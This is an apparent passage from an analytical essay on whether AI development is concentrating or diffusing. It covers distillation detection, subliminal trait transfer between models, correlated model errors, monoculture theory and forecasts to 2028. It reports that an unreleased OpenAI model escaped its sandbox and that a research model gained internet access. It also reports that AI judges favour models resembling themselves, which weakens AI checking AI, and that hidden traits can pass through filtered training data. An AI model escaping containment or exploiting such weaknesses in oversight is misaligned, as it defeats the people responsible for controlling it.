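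Distillation is also hard to prove after the fact. Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025), in *Who Taught You That?*, tried to pick a student model's teacher from a list of candidates. Overlapping phrases did not reliably identify the teacher, but students did pick up their teachers' preferred grammatical patterns. The method in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) compares the student with the base model it started from, so outsiders can't use it when the developer keeps that base model private.

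A teacher's developer can make detection much easier by planting a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in the text. In *WoE Wrote It?* (2026), researchers trained a Llama model on text from watermarked teachers. They detected the watermark in about 80 percent of the student's texts, compared with 1.3 or 1.4 percent when the teacher had no watermark, so ten texts would usually be enough to tell the two cases apart. This works only if the developer planted the watermark before the copying began, so it can't settle the existing accusations against Chinese developers.

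### Subliminal learning

Even proof that one model had learned from another would not show how much it had inherited. Experiments on subliminal learning, in which a model picks up traits from data that seem unrelated to them, partly answer this question.

In the original experiment, reported in 2025, Cloud and colleagues told a teacher model that it loved owls and asked it to continue lists of numbers. They discarded any answer that contained anything other than numbers, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same base model on the remaining lists. When they asked this student for its favourite animal, it often named the owl.

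Cloud and colleagues' explanation depends on shared starting weights. When the student learns to imitate the teacher on any task, its weights move in roughly the same direction as the teacher's did. If the teacher's weights moved towards a preference for owls, the student's tend to as well. This explanation doesn't apply to a student with different starting weights, and Cloud and colleagues didn't find the effect between models with different bases.

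Researchers disagree about how robust subliminal learning is. Most experiments use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the prompt. One student model named the wolf, its teacher's favorite animal, in 50 percent of answers when the test used the same system prompt as the training. Without that prompt, it named the wolf in 13 percent, close to the 9 percent for a model with no such training.

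Feng and colleagues dispute Nief and colleagues' claim that the effect is an artifact of LoRA. When they tuned the learning rate separately for each setting, smaller LoRA add-ons transferred the trait more strongly. With a teacher that favored cats, a student with the smallest add-on named the cat 87 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent for a student trained on all its weights. But penalties that kept the student near its starting point also strengthened the effect, and with much more data it appeared even when they trained all the weights. The effect therefore seems real, but its strength depends heavily on how the student is trained.

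In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) give the most detailed evidence on transfer between different base models. They trained students on number lists from teachers biased toward an animal and compared them with control students whose teachers had no bias. For small models from the Pythia family, the table shows how often a student preferred the animal more strongly than every control did, and the median gain in those cases.

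| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among them |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different sizes | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

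A shared base is therefore not necessary, but it makes a large difference. The difference was smaller within the OLMo family, where the median gain was 9.6 points for the same model and 2.5 points for models with different starting weights and training data. All these models are much smaller than frontier models, so the exact ratios may not hold at that scale.

How often a teacher uses each number may explain part of the transfer between different bases. When Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's lists with random numbers that appeared at the same frequencies, they preserved 40 to 92 percent of the transfer between copies of the same Pythia model. A bias that changes which numbers a teacher favours might therefore also reach a student with a different base.

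Capabilities can pass between models in the same way. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), researchers trained a student model on a Qwen teacher's answers to ordinary instructions. The teacher was good at counting letters, and both models came from the same base. In the most successful set-up, the student's letter-counting accuracy rose by 32.5 points to 59.8 percent. When the researchers trained Nvidia's Nemotron on a Qwen teacher's answers, Nemotron scored 9.5 percent, about the same as before.

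A shared lineage can remain detectable after fine-tuning. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) compares two versions of one OLMo model, one for following instructions and one for reasoning. Researchers extracted the internal pattern associated with a trait from one version and tested whether it helped predict text that the other version had produced with that trait. When the text was ordinary language, the pattern helped almost as much as one taken from the same version, but it helped less when the text was lists of numbers. Patterns from a different model family didn't help.

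Distillation between different bases therefore looks like a much weaker form of descent than sharing weights. If a developer trains its own base model on Claude's answers, the model can acquire the skills and attitudes those answers display, but probably few of Claude's hidden traits. Ordinary text can still convey more than readers notice, however. Feng and colleagues describe experiments where a preference passed between model families even after a filter had removed every obvious reference to it. Later researchers found that the filtered text still contained subtle traces of the preference, which people could often spot.

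The risk is greater among the thousands of models that share a base. If a company fine-tunes Qwen on text written by another company's version of Qwen, the resulting model could pick up a trait that neither company intended and that no search of the training data would reveal.

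## Testing whether different AI systems make the same errors

AI systems with no shared lineage can still make the same mistakes, because their developers often use similar data and methods. The theory of algorithmic monoculture explains why that could be harmful, starting with the simpler case in which everyone uses one algorithm.

### How a better algorithm can leave everyone worse off

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) models two firms that each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own evaluator or with a more accurate algorithm that both can use. The firms hire in random order, and each takes its highest-ranked candidate still available.

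Suppose two firms are hiring from three candidates, worth 10, 5 and 0 to whoever hires them. Each firm's own evaluator mistakenly ranks the best candidate last 20 percent of the time, independently of the other's, and otherwise ranks all three correctly. The algorithm makes the same mistake 5 percent of the time. If both firms use their own evaluators, the best candidate goes unhired only when both are wrong, which happens 4 percent of the time. If both use the algorithm, the best candidate goes unhired 5 percent of the time. The table shows the average value of a firm's hire.

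| The firm uses | Rival uses its own evaluator | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Its own evaluator | 7.30 | 7.08 |
| The algorithm | 7.83 | 7.25 |

Whatever its rival does, each firm does better with the algorithm. Both therefore adopt it, and both end up with 7.25 instead of 7.30.

Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that this can happen however accurate the firms' own evaluators are, provided two conditions hold. When two equally accurate rankings disagree about the best candidate, each ranking's first choice must still be better on average than its second. A firm that hires second must also do better when the firm ahead of it uses a less accurate ranking. Many standard ranking models meet both conditions, but some don't, and in one of those, sharing a ranking makes no difference.

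The losses are usually small. In one of Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples, three firms get an average of 0.551 each with the algorithm and 0.552 without it. In another, the loss is about 4 percent. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to be a grave risk to overall welfare in the hiring markets it covers. The loss can be much larger when a bad hire costs more than it brings in, because overall welfare can then go from positive to negative.

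If companies choose among several developers' models instead of using one algorithm, how much they lose depends on how independent the models' errors are, which researchers can measure.

### Counting shared wrong answers

To test whether two systems make the same errors, researchers can take the questions both get wrong and count how often they choose the same wrong answer. On a question with four options, three are wrong, so two systems that pick among them at random would agree a third of the time. Counting agreement across all questions is a worse test because accurate systems agree whenever both are right. Two unrelated systems that are each right 90 percent of the time will both be right on 81 percent of questions.

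In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested whether models make the same errors on two public leaderboards. They also had 20 models rate how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions. People rated 450 of the 1,800 pairs, and the researchers checked whether the models' ratings differed from the human ones in the same direction.

| Dataset | Models | Items | Result | Expected by chance |
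|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM, run by Stanford | 71 | 14,042 questions | Same wrong answer 60% of the time | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 questions | Same wrong answer 42% of the time | 13% |
| Résumés | 20 | 1,800 pairs | Departures from human ratings strongly correlated | No correlation |

Agreement was above chance for every pair of models on Hugging Face and for 97.5 percent of pairs on HELM. One pair on HELM, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3, gave the same wrong answer 99.9 percent of the time when both were wrong. Kim and colleagues know of no public connection between the two. Agreement that high would be a good reason to investigate whether they share a lineage.

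Kim and colleagues then estimated how much a shared developer or architecture adds to the agreement rate between two models. On Hugging Face, a shared developer added about 7 percentage points and a shared architecture added about 8. On HELM, a shared developer added only 2 points.

More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. On HELM, the predicted agreement rate was 60 percent for two models of average accuracy and 74 percent for two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate. On Hugging Face, the same difference in accuracy added only about 5 percentage points, less than a shared developer or architecture did. Together, these factors explained between a third and two thirds of the variation in agreement between models.

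Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached the same conclusion about capability with a different measure. They compare how often two models give the same answer, $c_{\text{obs}}$, with how often they would if they were equally accurate but unrelated, $c_{\text{exp}}$:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

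Two unrelated models that each answer 80 percent of four-option questions correctly would agree on about 65 percent of them. If two models with the same accuracy agree on 83 percent, $\kappa$ is about 0.5. The full measure also uses the probability that each model gives to every option, which distinguishes a confident mistake from a near tie. Goel and colleagues found that $\kappa$ rises as models become more capable.

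Their main concern is that developers increasingly use one AI model to check another. They had nine models judge other models' answers and found that judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after allowing for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model marked 71 percent of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67 percent of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate. Using another developer's model as the judge therefore doesn't guarantee an independent check.

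### Similar answers to open questions

Most requests people make to AI systems have no single correct answer. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 models with 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The researchers wrote everyday requests, such as asking for travel advice, and showed people several replies that reflected different values. Some replies were more religious or traditional and others more secular, and some put security first while others emphasised self-expression.

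People's preferences varied widely within every country. The models' replies in English were nearly all secular and favoured self-expression, and they matched only 41 percent of people's preferences. The comparison is imperfect because people chose from a list while the models wrote freely.

This similarity seems to come from the models' default behaviour rather than a limit on what they can produce. When Zhang and colleagues sampled four replies from a model in the usual way, at least one reflected traditional values only 15 percent of the time. When they asked the model for four replies with diverse values, the figure rose to 60 percent. Users can therefore get around this kind of monoculture by asking for diverse replies, but that doesn't help with a factual error nobody has noticed.

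### Converting correlation into a number of systems

If several systems estimate the same quantity, averaging their answers cancels some of their errors. The more correlated the errors are, the less they cancel. If $n$ systems have errors with variance $\sigma^2$ and an average correlation of $\rho$ between pairs, the variance of their average is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\big(1 + (n-1)\rho\big)$$

With $m$ fully independent systems it would be $\sigma^2/m$. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent systems:

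$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

Ten systems with $\rho = 0.5$ are therefore worth about 1.8 independent ones. Adding more helps very little, because the effective number cannot exceed $1/\rho$, which is 2 here.

The formula holds when the systems' errors have the same variance and the user weights every answer equally. It also requires a correlation between errors, and the 60 percent agreement rate on HELM is not a correlation, so using 0.6 in the formula would be a mistake. The formula also doesn't cover a bias that all the systems share, because averaging can't remove it.

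A correlation coefficient can make rare shared failures look less serious than they are. If two fraud detectors each miss one fraud in a hundred and their misses have a correlation of 0.5, both miss the same fraud about once in every 200 frauds. That is about fifty times as often as if their misses were independent. For a bank, the rate of joint failure is more useful than the correlation.

### Correlated forecasts

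Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, tested whether AI systems make similar errors when they predict events. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro estimated the probability of yes for 568 questions with known outcomes from Metaculus, a forecasting site. A model's error was its probability minus the outcome, counted as 1 for yes and 0 for no. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, and it was 0.78 after Spiro removed questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training.

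Spiro concludes that the three models are worth about 1.3 independent ones, although the formula above gives 1.2. More seriously, some of the correlation comes from how Spiro defines an error. Every forecaster's error includes the same outcome, which nobody could fully predict. If two people who know nothing independently pick random probabilities between 40 and 60 percent, and half the questions turn out yes, their errors have a correlation of about 0.99. The 0.77 correlation therefore can't show how independent the models are. A better test would compare how far each model's forecast departs from the human crowd's.

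All three models overestimated the chance of a yes outcome, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is better evidence of a shared error. The overestimate is too large to be explained by bad luck in the 568 outcomes, and averaging the three forecasts wouldn't remove it.

Spiro also looked for signs that the models' errors had spread to human forecasters. For 179 questions that were open when ChatGPT launched in November 2022, he compared the crowd's forecasts before the launch with those at least three months later. The crowd's forecasts had moved towards the models' forecasts, but also towards the truth. After allowing for the move towards the truth, Spiro found no significant influence from the models.

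This is weak evidence that the errors don't spread. If the true effect was as small as Spiro's estimate, the study had only a 23 percent chance of detecting it. The models he tested also didn't exist in early 2023, so the forecasters couldn't have consulted them. Metaculus forecasters are also unusually good. Their error on a standard score was about half the best model's, so they had little reason to defer to AI.

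The influence may have run mainly from humans to models. Before ChatGPT, human forecasters were most overconfident on many of the same topics as the models, which suggests that the models learned the bias from human writing. But that comparison covers only five topics, and the resemblance disappeared in later questions, possibly by chance.

### What counts as chance

All these results depend on how often unrelated systems would make the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues assumed that such systems would choose among the wrong answers at random, but some wrong answers are more tempting than others. If one of three wrong options attracts three quarters of all mistakes and the other two split the rest evenly, two unrelated systems will choose the same wrong answer 59 percent of the time when both are wrong, which is almost exactly the rate on HELM.

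Difficulty has a similar effect. Suppose half the questions on a test are easy and half are hard, and each of two unconnected systems gets 95 percent of the easy ones and 45 percent of the hard ones right. The two systems will miss the same question about 15 percent of the time, because their mistakes fall mainly on the hard questions. Multiplying their overall error rates, 30 percent each, gives only 9 percent.

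Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalysed the two leaderboards in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, using a method from educational testing that estimates each model's ability and how hard each answer option is to judge correctly. Accounting for difficulty greatly reduced the apparent monoculture, and the correlations between some pairs of models went from strongly positive to slightly negative.

This doesn't prove that the models are independent, because Jo and colleagues had to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers. If every model has the same blind spot, the questions it affects will look hard. When they analysed only OpenAI's models, which probably have a lot in common, the correlations almost vanished. The correlations reappeared as they added models from other developers, which answered some of the "hard" questions correctly. Monoculture is therefore hardest to detect when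 nearly all the available models belong to it.

Jo and colleagues prove that a flexible enough baseline can account for every shared error, so an analyst has to justify what the baseline is allowed to explain. They still found evidence of monoculture on Hugging Face, where models fell into two clusters that matched model family and contributor better than accuracy or subject strengths. On HELM, they couldn't tell whether the models were independent or too alike for the method to work.

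The right baseline depends on the decision. A bank estimating how often its fraud detectors will fail together should use the raw rate, because the loss is the same whether the case was hard or the systems were related. Someone deciding whether another developer's model would have caught the fraud needs to adjust for how hard the case was, since more variety wouldn't help with a case that every possible system would miss.

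### Why separate systems might agree

Capable systems may give the same right answers because they are all becoming more accurate, but that would not explain why they give the same wrong ones. If accuracy were all they had in common, they would make fewer mistakes, and the remaining mistakes would vary from system to system.

Greater accuracy could still make errors look more alike in two ways, even if the models themselves have not become more alike. As models improve, the questions they still get wrong may increasingly be those with one very tempting wrong answer. And if the answer key is wrong, good models will agree on the right answer and the test will count it as a shared error. The rise in similarity that Kim and Goel found therefore probably overstates how much models are converging.

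The models may also organise information in similar ways. Kim and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers translated one model's internal representations of text into another's and found similar activity at similar depths in different networks. This could explain both kinds of agreement, because models that learn the same patterns from human writing will learn its common misconceptions as well as its facts.

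Models trained on the same data can make the same errors even if their designs differ. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) studies how often several such models all get a case wrong. Suppose one person in a thousand belongs to an unusual group, and a developer needs examples of that group to judge its members correctly. A random sample of 1,000 people has a 37 percent chance of including none of them. If five developers all train on that sample, there is a 37 percent chance that all five lack examples of the group, compared with 0.7 percent if each collects its own sample.

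Training again with a different random start can help when the data are adequate and the error comes from chance events in training, but not when the data don't cover the case. The proofs concern simple yes-or-no classifiers, but the distinction probably applies to frontier developers too. If five companies train separately on much the same web pages, they have five chances to avoid a training accident, but training separately doesn't help them learn what those pages leave out.

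### Whether uniformity is harmful

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue that the harms of monoculture are smaller than its critics suppose. Critics often complain that if every employer uses the same algorithm, some people will never find work. Hedden and Raghavan reply that a shared algorithm doesn't change the number of jobs. If two firms fill two jobs from three candidates, one candidate is left out whether the firms use one ranking or two.

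The résumé experiment gives some support to each side. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. If the firms had ranked applicants independently at random, about 0.3 percent of applicants would have gotten no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 percent got none. But some of those applicants may have been unsuitable. And when each firm could hire only one person, the applicants who were hired got jobs they liked better if all firms used the same model.

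Hedden and Raghavan take the loss of information more seriously, because several independent evaluators together have more information than one. They point out that a single algorithm could combine all the evaluators' estimates. In their simulations, this combined algorithm chose the best candidates, separate evaluators did almost as well, and one ordinary algorithm did somewhat worse. However, someone would still have to pay for all the separate estimates.

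They find the loss of exploration the most convincing objection. If everyone relies on the same early results, a good option that does badly at first by chance may never be tried again. Groups that don't share their results are less likely to all give up on it. In simulations with two options, separate groups were more likely to discover which was better.

Accuracy can also matter more than variety. When Kim and colleagues simulated several hiring arrangements with language models, firms hired the best people when each used a recent model from one of five developers, even though those models' errors were more alike than those of randomly chosen models.

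The defence based on a fixed number of jobs doesn't apply to every use of AI. If one bank's system misses a fraud, that doesn't mean another bank's will catch one, so all of them can lose money at once. Uniformity is therefore a bigger problem where failures add up, as in security and finance, than where firms are filling a fixed number of jobs.

### Adjusting a count of developers

The effective number of systems shows how much a count of developers could overstate the variety of their errors.

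| Average error correlation | Five developers | Ten developers | Most possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 | No limit |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 5.3 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

If the number of developers doubled from five to ten while the correlation between their systems' errors rose from 0.3 to 0.5, the effective number of developers would fall from 2.3 to 1.8, meaning less variety in errors.

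Nobody can yet say which row describes the frontier, because the studies of errors mostly tested models from 2024 or earlier and their agreement rates can't be converted directly into correlations. There is good evidence that raw errors are positively correlated, but much less agreement on how much correlation would remain after allowing for question difficulty. A forecaster should therefore use a range of values and avoid treating ten developers as ten independent checks.

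The adjustment applies only to errors, so the original count is still the right one for questions about competition or agreements. As Kim and colleagues point out, leaderboards already collect the answers needed to measure shared errors, and their operators could publish the results whenever they add a new model.

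## Turning the measurements into a forecast

A forecast that "AI will concentrate" is impossible to disprove, because almost any outcome will look like concentration on some measure. A useful forecast specifies a quantity, a data source, a date and a rule for settling it. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026) gives a good example from another subject, predicting that by May 2027 the correlation between models' scores on a coding test and a science test will be above 0.5 in any panel of more than 30 frontier models.

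### Four questions for the end of 2028

The ranges in this table are a judgment about what each account implies. A result between them would favour neither.

| Quantity at the end of 2028 | Data source | Monoculture range | Diffusion range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers within six months of the leader | Epoch Capabilities Index | 1 or 2 | 8 or more |
| Two largest users' share of running AI compute | Epoch AI's estimates | Over 50% | Under 25% |
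| Average open-weight lag, October to December | Artificial Analysis Progress Index v1 | Over 12 months | Under 6 months |
| Change since 2026 in how often models share a wrong answer | A new test of five developers' models | Up 10 points or more | No rise |

Forecasters can settle the first question by counting the developers that, on 31 December 2028, have a public model from their own pretraining run that scores at least as high as the best public model did on 30 June that year. Both scores should come from the same edition of the index. On 28 May 2026, an equivalent rule would have counted at least four developers: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta. Moonshot would have just missed, because Kimi K2.6 scored a point or two below Gemini 3 Pro, the leader six months earlier. That gap is well within the margin of error, so forecasters should agree beforehand to use the central estimate.

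To answer the compute question, forecasters should add up the compute of whichever two developers use the most by then and divide it by all the AI compute running in the world. By Epoch's median estimates, the top two at the end of 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, used 21 percent of the total if 16 million H100e were running, but 28 percent if only 12 million were. The total depends on the assumed delay between a chip's sale and its use, so forecasters need to fix that delay, say at one quarter. They should also exclude the chips that cloud companies use to sell OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, which Epoch AI thinks could add as much as 5 percent of the world total. At the growth rates in Epoch's illustration, OpenAI and Anthropic's share would grow from 15–20 percent at the end of 2025 to 36–47 percent three years later, which is between the two ranges.

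Raschka's method can settle the open-weight question. For each day from October to December 2028, the lag is the number of days since a public proprietary model first matched the score of the best open-weight model. Averaging the daily lags keeps a release in the last week from deciding the answer. The index must stay the same throughout. PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier* reports that Artificial Analysis rebuilt its main index in 2026 so that developers couldn't train on most of the test. According to Tom's Hardware, Chinese models fell slightly further behind on the benchmarks Artificial Analysis added. Raschka used a separate Artificial Analysis index. If the company retires that index before 2028, the Epoch Capabilities Index is a reasonable substitute.

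The question about shared errors needs the most preparation, because someone has to measure the starting point. One approach is to give the best models from five developers a set of private questions with ten options each, and record how often each pair gives the same wrong answer when both are wrong. A second test in December 2028 would use new questions, hard enough that the models again get about half of them right, so that greater accuracy alone doesn't raise the rate.

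### The record of earlier forecasts

In early April 2023 a Google engineer, whom Fortune (2023) identifies as Luke Sernau, argued in an internal memo that neither Google nor OpenAI had a "moat", a lasting advantage over rivals. Patel and Ahmad (2023) published the leaked memo a month later in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"* and said they disagreed with it. Meta's LLaMA model had leaked in March, and volunteers were already fine-tuning it for about $100. Sernau expected customers to stop paying for restricted models once free ones were comparable, and he expected open models to overtake OpenAI's eventually.

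Sernau was right that adapting models would become cheap and that many people would do it. *Economies of Open Intelligence* finds that downloads of open models became much less concentrated among a few developers, especially from early 2024. He also saw that a small, well-chosen dataset could be very effective for training, and he described a model trained on ChatGPT conversations nearly three years before distillation became a subject of political dispute.

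Sernau was wrong about revenue and scale. Customers still pay OpenAI and Anthropic far more than they pay open-weight developers. He thought giant models were slowing Google down, but the strongest open models now come from companies that themselves train very large models, such as Amazon's 1.1-trillion-parameter Ergo.

Part of the problem was that much of Sernau's evidence came from people comparing chatbots' answers. In one test, people preferred a small open model to ChatGPT, or had no preference, more than half the time. Yet Llama-2-70B, a much larger model that Meta released in July 2023, scored only about half as high as GPT-3.5 Turbo on the benchmarks that Cloutier and colleagues chose. They think open models became capable of many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's revenue only in the summer of 2026. If so, Sernau was about three years early. It's still unclear whether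 customers will stop paying for closed models.

Epoch AI did better in 2024 by estimating how far open-weight models lagged behind closed ones instead of predicting which would win. According to *Beyond the Binary* (2026), it estimated a lag of 5 to 22 months, depending on the task, and expected the gap to close rapidly. Most estimates for 2026 were between 3 and 10 months, so the gap narrowed but didn't close.

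Vipra and Korinek warned of natural monopoly in 2023, and their 2024 paper repeated the warning more mildly. INET's *Neural Network Effects*, which summarises the 2024 paper, describes a real risk that the market could "tip" towards monopoly or oligopoly. Vipra and Korinek were right that costs would rise and that a few companies would collect most of the revenue, but the number of capable developers grew. *Artificial Intelligence* counts 164 frontier models released in 2025, 79 from China and 68 from the United States, with little concentration by developer, though it gives minor models the same weight as flagships. The INET essay also argued that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had locked up scarce compute, data and talent, and that habit would keep users with the leaders, but Anthropic overtook OpenAI in revenue within two years.

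The essay's warning is hard to score because it has no date or probability. "Monopoly or oligopoly" could also mean anything from one firm to half a dozen, so the market of late 2026 could count for or against it.

The third forecast was that American export controls on chips, introduced in 2022, would keep Chinese developers well behind. DeepSeek's R1 was the first serious challenge to it. Dario Amodei told ChinaTalk that three to five American companies could make frontier or near-frontier models, and that one Chinese company had now joined them. He argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that this made the controls more important.

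Chinese developers have been short of compute, and none has set a record on the Epoch Capabilities Index since 2023. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) cites an estimate that Huawei will produce only 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and 2 percent in 2027. But the gap in capability is far smaller than the gap in chips. In November 2026 Amodei wrote that American companies were rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

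Anthropic credits the controls with holding China back and attributes the small gap to talent, loopholes and distillation. That may be true, but this explanation would fit a large gap as well as a small one. A better forecast would predict separately how many chips get through and how much that changes the lag. Tom's Hardware reports that the Commerce Department tightened its rules on data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies, and that Z.ai has reportedly delayed releases because of it. This may already be a test of Anthropic's explanation, since the Chinese lag should grow in 2027 if the controls matter as much as Anthropic claims.

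### Updating on three observations

Suppose a forecaster assumes that either the diffusion account or the monoculture account is right about 2028, and starts with even odds. The forecaster estimates how likely each observation would be under each account, divides one probability by the other to get a likelihood ratio, and multiplies the odds by that ratio to update them. All the numbers here are illustrative.

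| Observation in late 2026 | Probability under diffusion | Probability under monoculture | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least ten developers train their own leading systems | 60% | 20% | 3 |
| Open-weight models lag by about six months | 80% | 20% | 4 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic take about 30% of new compute | 40% | 80% | 0.5 |

Multiplying the three ratios gives odds of 6 to 1, or an 86 percent chance that the diffusion account is right. That is too confident, because the number of developers and the short lag partly reflect the same copying. Distillation and open weights help newcomers build their own systems, and they also help followers keep up. Once the forecaster knows there are many developers, a short lag is less surprising under either account. The second ratio should therefore take the first observation as given:

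$$\text{odds} = 1 \times LR_{\text{count}} \times LR_{\text{lag, given count}} \times LR_{\text{compute}}$$

Suppose that, when there are many developers, a short lag is 90 percent likely under diffusion and 60 percent likely under monoculture. The second ratio then falls from 4 to 1.5. This makes the final odds 2.25 to 1 and the chance of diffusion 69 percent. If the lag added no information beyond the count, the ratio would be 1 and the chance of diffusion would be 60 percent.

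The two ratios multiply to 4.5 whichever observation comes first. With these probabilities, a forecaster who starts with the lag uses its full ratio of 4, but the ratio for the number of developers then drops from 3 to 1.125.

More evidence of the same kind will barely change the odds. It would be more useful to know whether followers keep up when they can no longer copy the leaders.

### Four shocks

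To see how a sudden change would show up in the data, suppose the leaders improve by 14 points a year. An open-weight follower is six months, or 7 points, behind and improves at the same rate. The table shows the two gaps three months after each shock.

| Shock | Score gap | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7 points | 6 months |
| Leaders pause training | 3.5 points | 6 months |
| Leaders stop releasing their best systems | 3.5 points in public, still 7 in private | 6 months in public |
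| Open-weight developers close their models | 10.5 points | 9 months |
| AI-run research doubles the leaders' pace | 10.5 points | 6 months |

If the leaders pause training, the score gap narrows first. The lag stays at six months because the follower is still reaching scores that the leaders reached before the pause. If the pause lasts six months, the follower catches up and the lag drops to zero. In practice, even the score gap would start narrowing later, since the leaders could still release models they had finished training.

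Several leaders did pause in 2026. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused frontier training in August after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain it. OpenAI paused again in September after a research model gained limited internet access. That pause lasted 11 days, according to the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic put off pretraining its next model until at least January 2027. Smaller-scale research continued, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), so the delay is only partial.

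These pauses are too short to show up clearly in the gap between leaders and open models. At 14 points a year, an 11-day pause amounts to about 0.4 points and a six-week pause to about 1.6, both less than the uncertainty in a typical score. The pauses matter more between close rivals. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes an essay in which Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Yicai's *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (2026) reports that OpenAI says its September pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage. If only one leader paused for several months, the first visible effect would probably be a rival taking first place.

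A long pause by all the leaders might also slow the followers. *America First* suggests that coordinated pacing in the United States would slow open models elsewhere too, though it calls this speculation. If so, the score gap would narrow more slowly than in the table.

If leaders stop releasing their best systems, the gap in public scores also narrows at first, so outsiders can't tell this from a pause using public scores alone. Followers would slow down later if they had relied on the leaders' outputs. Leaders have already restricted some releases. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* reports that Anthropic recently suspended the release of new frontier models to the general public. According to PYMNTS, OpenAI limited GPT-6 Cyber to approved customers after it found 81 previously unknown, high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser during testing.

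When open-weight developers stop releasing their models' weights, the open-weight lag immediately starts growing by one day every day. It can also jump. If the best open model on 3 December 2026 had been Amazon's Ergo instead of Kimi K3.1 Pro, Raschka's lag would have been 177 days instead of 93. The number of frontier developers wouldn't change, but companies that fine-tune open models would have to keep using older ones. This shock may have begun. Anthropic claims that Chinese developers seem to be moving away from open releases, and Tom's Hardware reports that Alibaba offers its larger Qwen 4 model only as a paid service. American newcomers could fill some of the gap. Thinking Machines Lab's Inkling 2 Mini scored the same as Alibaba's widely used Qwen 3.8-27B.

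If AI-run research doubles the leaders' pace but not the followers', the score gap starts widening immediately. The lag stays at six months for the first six months, so a forecaster who watched only the lag would miss the change during that time. The lag then grows to nine months one year after the speedup and 15 months after two years. If the followers' pace also doubles, the gap stays at 7 points and the lag shrinks to three months.

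The best evidence on this shock is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that, on Anthropic's own index, its models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in compute didn't explain this, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

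The estimate is fragile. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other developers' models are included. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Co-founder Sam McCandlish said that publishing the details could show others how to go faster (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). If he's right, secrecy may keep some of the acceleration within Anthropic for a while.

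Anthropic has also introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to help build the next one. UNN reports that this is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei recommended. The wait might slow the feedback loop a little, but it wouldn't offset a doubling of pace.

### Published forecasts and scenarios

Anthropic's *2028*, from May 2026, describes two scenarios for the American lead over China in AI. If the United States tightens export controls and disrupts distillation, Anthropic thinks the country could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. If it doesn't, Chinese developers come close to the frontier or overtake it. Anthropic expects "transformative" AI systems to have arrived by 2028, and assumes that an advantage in compute will grow into an advantage in algorithms. It gives neither scenario a probability, and it would benefit commercially from the policies it recommends.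 The scenarios compare only countries, so they don't show whether one American company would hold the lead or several would share it.

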